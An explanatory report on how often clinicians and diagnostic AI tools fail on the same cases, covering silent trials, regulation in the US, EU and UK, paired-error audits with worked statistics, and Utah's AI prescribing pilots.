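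Silent running is the best of these stages for measuring shared difficulty, because clinicians make real decisions at normal prevalence without any influence from the aid. The hospital can compare the clinicians' answers with the aid's once it knows which patients were ill, though this may take years for cancers that both missed.

Silent trials also record few joint failures. If 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer and the clinician and the AI miss the same eight, the joint failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 19%. Even a much longer silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the AI's output, because they never see it.

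### First use with patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the live use of AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model, at clinics run by Penda Health. The tool reviewed the records of patient visits and gave a red response to those with serious problems. Raters later found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment than those without it.

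The researchers also counted visits that still had a red response at the end. After active deployment began, this happened in 20% of visits with the tool and 40% of those in the comparison group. The difference shows that clinicians responded to the tool, but not that they were right to do so, since a red response can disappear because the clinician corrected a mistake or followed an incorrect warning. The raters' findings are better evidence of benefit because they do not depend on the tool's own assessments.

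A study like this could also measure joint failures by counting the errors that raters found in visits the tool had judged acceptable. In the comparison group, where the tool could not affect decisions, joint failures would reflect cases that were difficult for both the clinician and the tool. A higher rate among clinicians who had the tool would suggest that its approval had made them less careful.

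### What US regulators require

Developers of software that detects abnormalities in medical images must show the FDA that it improves clinicians' performance in the intended patients, a requirement that goes beyond standalone accuracy. The FDA's guidance on designing reader studies is not binding and does not cover diagnostic or triage software. It includes no recommendation to report how often unaided readers and the software were wrong on the same case, although a fully crossed study produces the necessary data.

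In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain radiology AI products for detection, diagnosis and triage from review before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency instead pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, which set out future updates that the FDA agrees to in advance. If such a plan set targets only for the software's own accuracy, it could permit an update after which the software misses fewer cancers overall but marks fewer of those that readers miss.

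Some decision support needs no FDA review at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text issued on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
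3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Mammography AI does not meet the first criterion and remains a medical device. A program that suggests several diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results may meet all four. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the January changes to the US administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation.

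The FDA bases the fourth criterion partly on automation bias, which it expects to be worse when decisions are urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the criterion, because clinicians would have too little time to check its reasoning. This is a sensible precaution against clinicians being swayed by the software, but it does not address cases that are difficult for both. A clinician may study a program's reasons carefully and still accept a wrong diagnosis, because the symptoms that led to the program's error also mislead the clinician. The FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that their software meets the criterion, but it does not require them to measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

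FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate guidance on generative AI, which includes language models.

In August, FDA (2026) published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering evaluating these devices somewhat as medical authorities evaluate clinicians. Developers would first test a device's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. One option for the second step is shadow deployment, which could show which cases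 are difficult for both the device and clinicians if developers recorded clinicians' separate answers.

The paper also treats a device that works under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. This distinction is justified only as far as the supervisor notices the device's errors. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* says the FDA may accept more uncertainty before sale if there is more monitoring afterwards. Yet the agency had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused the radiology exemption, and errors that both the clinician and the device miss are among the hardest to find that way.

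### Human oversight in EU and UK rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. It does not limit how many of the system's errors they may miss, and it does not mention cases that are difficult for both the overseer and the system.

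Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much on its own, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed errors that researchers had deliberately put into a language model's advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stronger safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, generally requiring two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for medical AI.

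These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

In the UK, diagnostic software generally counts as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Rules for generative AI are still in development there too. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials discussed their efforts at a conference in October 2026. In England, health service standards also call for a clinical safety case from manufacturers (DCB0129) and from organisations that deploy health software (DCB0160).

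### Safety cases that rely on a clinician's review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists what could go wrong and what has been done to reduce each risk. For a diagnostic aid, one obvious hazard is a missed disease, and one obvious safeguard is that a clinician makes the final decision.

The strength of that safeguard depends on how often clinicians catch the aid's misses while they can see its output, not on their overall accuracy. In the British trial, readers caught only 41 of every 100 cancers the aid missed. A safety case based on their overall accuracy would put that figure at 76.

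Readers' unaided results on the same cancers would have been a much better guide in that trial, where seeing the aid's output changed readers' results little. But they would have been misleading for the AI tested by Taib and colleagues, because readers caught far fewer of its misses once they could see its output. A safety case therefore needs evidence on both whether readers and the aid find the same cases difficult and how seeing the aid's output changes readers' decisions.

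Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A radiologist asked to catch the errors of an AI that mostly misses very faint tumours may be in that position.

### Do reporting standards ask for error overlap?

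Reporting standards are checklists of what researchers should include in a paper. Amoei and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, current standards for clinical AI do not require researchers to report how often the clinician and the AI were wrong on the same case, and three widely used checklists are consistent with this.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, comes closest to covering errors shared by the clinician and the AI. Researchers who follow it report how clinicians used the system, how usable they found it and what errors occurred. They also report how often users agreed with the system's recommendations and why they departed from them. But the agreement rate includes cases where both were right, and it is measured after users have seen the AI's output. A paper could therefore meet every item without giving the share of cases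 on which the unaided clinician and the AI would both have been wrong.

CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, includes an item on analysing the AI's performance errors, but researchers can complete it without knowing what clinicians would have decided alone. Under STARD, the general standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers tabulate a test's results against the reference standard. They can do this separately for the clinicians and the AI without combining the two.

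The Swedish study of prevalence does not report how many cancers both the AI and the study radiologists working without it missed. A reader can work out from its tables that the AI failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers and that the radiologists missed 72. The number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 72, and would be about 22 if the errors were independent. The researchers had both the AI's and the radiologists' results for every woman, so they could have reported it.

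## Auditing error overlap before adoption

Hospitals can count shared errors themselves before they adopt a tool, without waiting for reporting standards to change. Amoei and colleagues propose a method for language models, which they call a paired-error audit.

### How a paired-error audit works

The hospital uses cases from its own patients, because overlap depends on the task, the case mix, the workflow and the version of the model. For each case:

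1. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer.
2. Evaluators give the same information to the model, whose version must not change during the audit.
3. They score both answers against a reference standard that they specified in advance.
4. They put the case in one of four cells, depending on who was right.

Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases.

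| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 cases, only the clinician was wrong in 80, where the model could have helped, and only the model was wrong in 60, where it could have misled the clinician. Both were wrong in 15 cases, or 1.5%. The clinicians' overall error rate was 9.5% and the model's was 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about seven cases (0.71%). The observed number is 2.1 times that.

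These counts show how many errors the model could correct, but not what clinicians would do with its answers, so the hospital then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model. Suppose they correct 50 of the 80 errors that only they made, adopt 20 of the 60 that only the model made, and keep the 15 shared errors. Their error rate falls from 9.5% to 6.5%. With the same first-stage counts, it would rise to 10% if they corrected only 30 and adopted 35.

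As in the mammography studies, shared errors that the reference standard misses would make the overlap look too small.

A language model can respond differently to identical input even when its version stays the same. One run per case is enough to estimate the average overlap, but several runs would show which shared errors happen every time.

### Weak correlations between rare errors

The correlation coefficient φ in this example is only 0.10, which most people would call weak, although shared errors are twice as common as independence predicts. With p and q again as the two error rates, the earlier conversion formula becomes

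joint failure rate ÷ independent rate = 1 + φ × √[(1 − p)(1 − q) / (p × q)]

The square root is large when errors are rare. In the example it is 10.8, so even a φ of 0.10 more than doubles the joint failure rate. The next table shows the effect of a φ of 0.10 at different error rates.

| Each party's error rate | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong if φ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
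| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 10.9 |

The ratio can mislead too. In the bottom row, joint errors are almost 11 times as common as expected, but the model is still right in 89% of the cases the clinician gets wrong. That percentage is probably the most useful figure for a hospital, because it is the share of its clinicians' errors that the model could correct. In the example from Amoei and colleagues, it is 84% (80 of 95), compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent. The overlap reduces the number of potential corrections by about eight per 1,000 cases.

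### How many cases are enough?

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to set a limit on the joint failure rate before the audit and reject any model that exceeds it. In their example, the limit is 1.2 times the rate that independent errors would produce, or 0.855% for this model. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which is entirely above the limit, so the model fails. A model passes only if the whole interval is below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital has to score more cases or restrict how clinicians use the model.

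Very few models could pass a 1,000-case audit. The whole interval is below the limit only if the audit finds no more than two joint errors, but a pair with independent errors makes seven on average. Amoei and colleagues report that such a pair would pass 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. By the same method, an 80% chance of passing would require about 31,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, that audit would take clinicians more than 5,000 hours.

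The audit needs so many cases because its precision depends on the number of joint errors. When seven are expected, chance alone typically moves the count by two or three in either direction, but the limit is less than two above seven. Nearly every 1,000-case audit of an independent pair would therefore be inconclusive, and a hospital that could not audit more cases would have to restrict a model that had nothing wrong with it.

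The limit can also favour the worse of two models. The second model in this table is invented.

| | Model in the example | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 7.5% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Ratio to independence | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians' errors that the model gets right | 84% | 80% |

The more accurate model exceeds the limit and the less accurate one meets it, even though it shares more errors with clinicians and could correct fewer of theirs. Amoei and colleagues also require a model to be accurate enough, which might rule out the less accurate model. The hospital would then reject both, including the more accurate one, which could correct most of its clinicians' errors.

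### Testing for a tolerable joint failure rate

A hospital could instead cap the joint failure rate. The table shows how often a pair would pass a 1,000-case audit under each rule if the clinicians' and the model's overall error rates matched those in the example. The 2% cap is only an illustration.

| True joint failure rate | Passes limit of 1.2 times independence | Passes ceiling of 2% |
|---|---|---|
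| 0.71% (independent errors) | 3% | 94% |
| 1.5% | Almost never | 18% |
| 2% | Almost never | 2% |

The ceiling makes an audit of 1,000 cases useful because a sample that small can distinguish 2% from 0.71%. The ceiling also relates more directly to harm, since patients are no better off when their clinician and the model are both wrong for unrelated reasons.

Somebody still has to decide what joint failure rate is tolerable, and a useless model could meet that ceiling. If clinicians were wrong in only 1.8% of cases, a model that repeated all their errors would still meet a 2% ceiling. The hospital should also require the model to be right in some minimum share of the cases that clinicians get wrong.

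Amoei and colleagues suggest a separate, tighter ceiling for cases where an error could cause serious harm. This is sensible but hard to test. If 1% of cases are of this kind, an audit of 1,000 would include about ten, which they describe as a minimum for detecting a problem but too few for a precise estimate.

### Oversampling hard cases and pooling hospitals

Joint errors are concentrated in hard cases, so a hospital can learn more from the same number of cases by including more hard ones. In the earlier example, one cancer in ten was hard, and the reader and the aid both missed 36% of hard cancers but only 0.25% of easy ones. A random sample of 1,000 cancers would estimate the joint failure rate of 3.8% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A sample of 500 hard and 500 easy cancers would halve the standard error to 0.3 points, and a random sample would need about 4,250 cancers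 to be as precise.

The mixed sample would contain about 181 joint misses, or 18%, so the analyst has to weight each group by its real share of patients to get back to 3.8%. One more joint miss among the easy cancers would then change the estimate as much as nine more among the hard ones. The hospital also has to define "hard" using something it knows before scoring, such as an unusual combination of symptoms, and the method gains little if that definition predicts errors poorly. Clinicians may behave differently if they notice that a test is full of hard cases, but the hospital can avoid this by recording their decisions in ordinary work and choosing afterwards which cases to score.

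For a yes-or-no decision, scoring only the cases on which the clinician and the model disagree would save time but miss every joint error, because when both are wrong they have given the same answer.

Combining 1,000 scored cases from each of twenty hospitals gives a sample of 20,000, but it can make errors look correlated when they are independent at every hospital. Suppose the clinician and the model are each wrong in 5% of cases at one hospital and 15% at another of the same size, with independent errors at both. In the combined data each is wrong in 10% of cases, so the expected joint error rate appears to be 1%. The actual rate is 1.25%, the average of 0.25% and 2.25%. The ratio of actual to expected joint errors is therefore 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1.2. Calculating the expected number of joint errors separately for each hospital and then adding these numbers avoids the problem.

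Even a correct pooled result describes only the average across hospitals. A local audit of 1,000 cases could show that one hospital was very different from the others, but not that it was the same. Pooling also requires every hospital to use the same version of the model and the same scoring rules.

### Release after clinician review in Utah

Utah is relying on a different kind of evidence in a pilot that started in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the software chooses among eight topical medicines. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) describes the review stages.

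| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after the AI has issued the prescriptions |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if the physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require the software to block the patient or pass the case to a physician. After the first stage, no clinician reviews routine prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, so errors that the physicians failed to notice could continue unchecked.

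One hundred patients are too few to rule out a fairly common error. If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97^100). A perfect record therefore cannot rule out a true error rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence on hard stops is weaker, because few patients may have one. If ten of the 100 did and the AI missed none, it could still be missing up to 26% of them at the same confidence level.

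Other Utah pilots use larger samples. The Utah Office of AI Policy required Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

A larger sample gives a more precise agreement rate but does not reveal errors that the reviewers share. Suppose one AI writes 4 wrong prescriptions in 100 and the physicians reject all 4, while another writes 12 wrong ones and the physicians reject only 4. Both have 96% agreement and would meet Nolla's benchmark. The physicians might approve the other 8 because the photographs are misleading or because the AI's choice influenced them. A second physician helps only by catching errors that the first missed.

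NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests before the launch. The weakness of this figure is that it can include cases where the AI and the doctors made the same error.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says companies should publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. This comparison is useful because it shows whether 95% agreement is high or low for the task. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that in an earlier pilot of prescription renewals by the company Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the cases of disagreement carried generally mild risks. But physicians who agree with one another can all be wrong about the same patient, and an analysis of disagreements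 leaves those cases out.

The pilot has other safeguards that could reveal some shared errors. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that those who do not improve see a clinician, who might find that the original diagnosis was wrong. Outside auditors also review records of the AI's decisions. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for acne because the most likely side effects of these medicines are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much harder to accept for drugs that can cause serious harm, and Nolla eventually wants its AI to handle a much wider range of medical decisions.

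In a paired-error audit, physicians would choose a treatment from the same photographs and history as the AI before seeing its choice. Experts would then score both choices, perhaps after examining the patient in person. At the rate in the example from Amoei and colleagues, 100 patients would probably yield only one or two shared errors. Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases would be a better source if physicians had judged them without the AI and the correct answers could be established.

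### Repeating the audit after an update

Amoei and colleagues propose that specific people at the hospital be responsible for ordering a new audit after any material change to the model or any sign of a safety problem, and that they have the power to pause the tool. Between audits, the hospital would score samples of cases from practice and recalculate the four counts. A rise in the joint failure rate or a fall in the number of clinicians' errors that the model catches would be a warning. Clinicians have to record their own answers before seeing the model's for these counts to remain comparable with the original audit.

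Repeating the audit will be hardest where vendors update their models often. But the first stage should take much less work the second time, because the hospital can reuse the cases, the clinicians' unaided answers and the reference standard, and run only the new version of the model.

Reusing the cases also makes a change easier to detect. Suppose an updated model still makes the 15 errors it shared with clinicians and now shares 8 more. If the hospital audited the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the rise from 15 to 23 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). On the same cases, eight new shared errors and no corrections are much stronger evidence of a real change (p = 0.008).

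Stored cases become less useful as the hospital's patients and clinicians change, and misleading if the developer uses them to improve the model. The second stage always needs new work from clinicians, who may trust the updated model more or less than the old one. A hospital also has to know when the model has been updated. Amoei and colleagues therefore want buyers, before they sign a contract, to secure access to the model's logs and the right to test it silently.

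Amoei and colleagues knew of no published audit of this kind when they wrote in October 2026, and none appears to have been published by early December.
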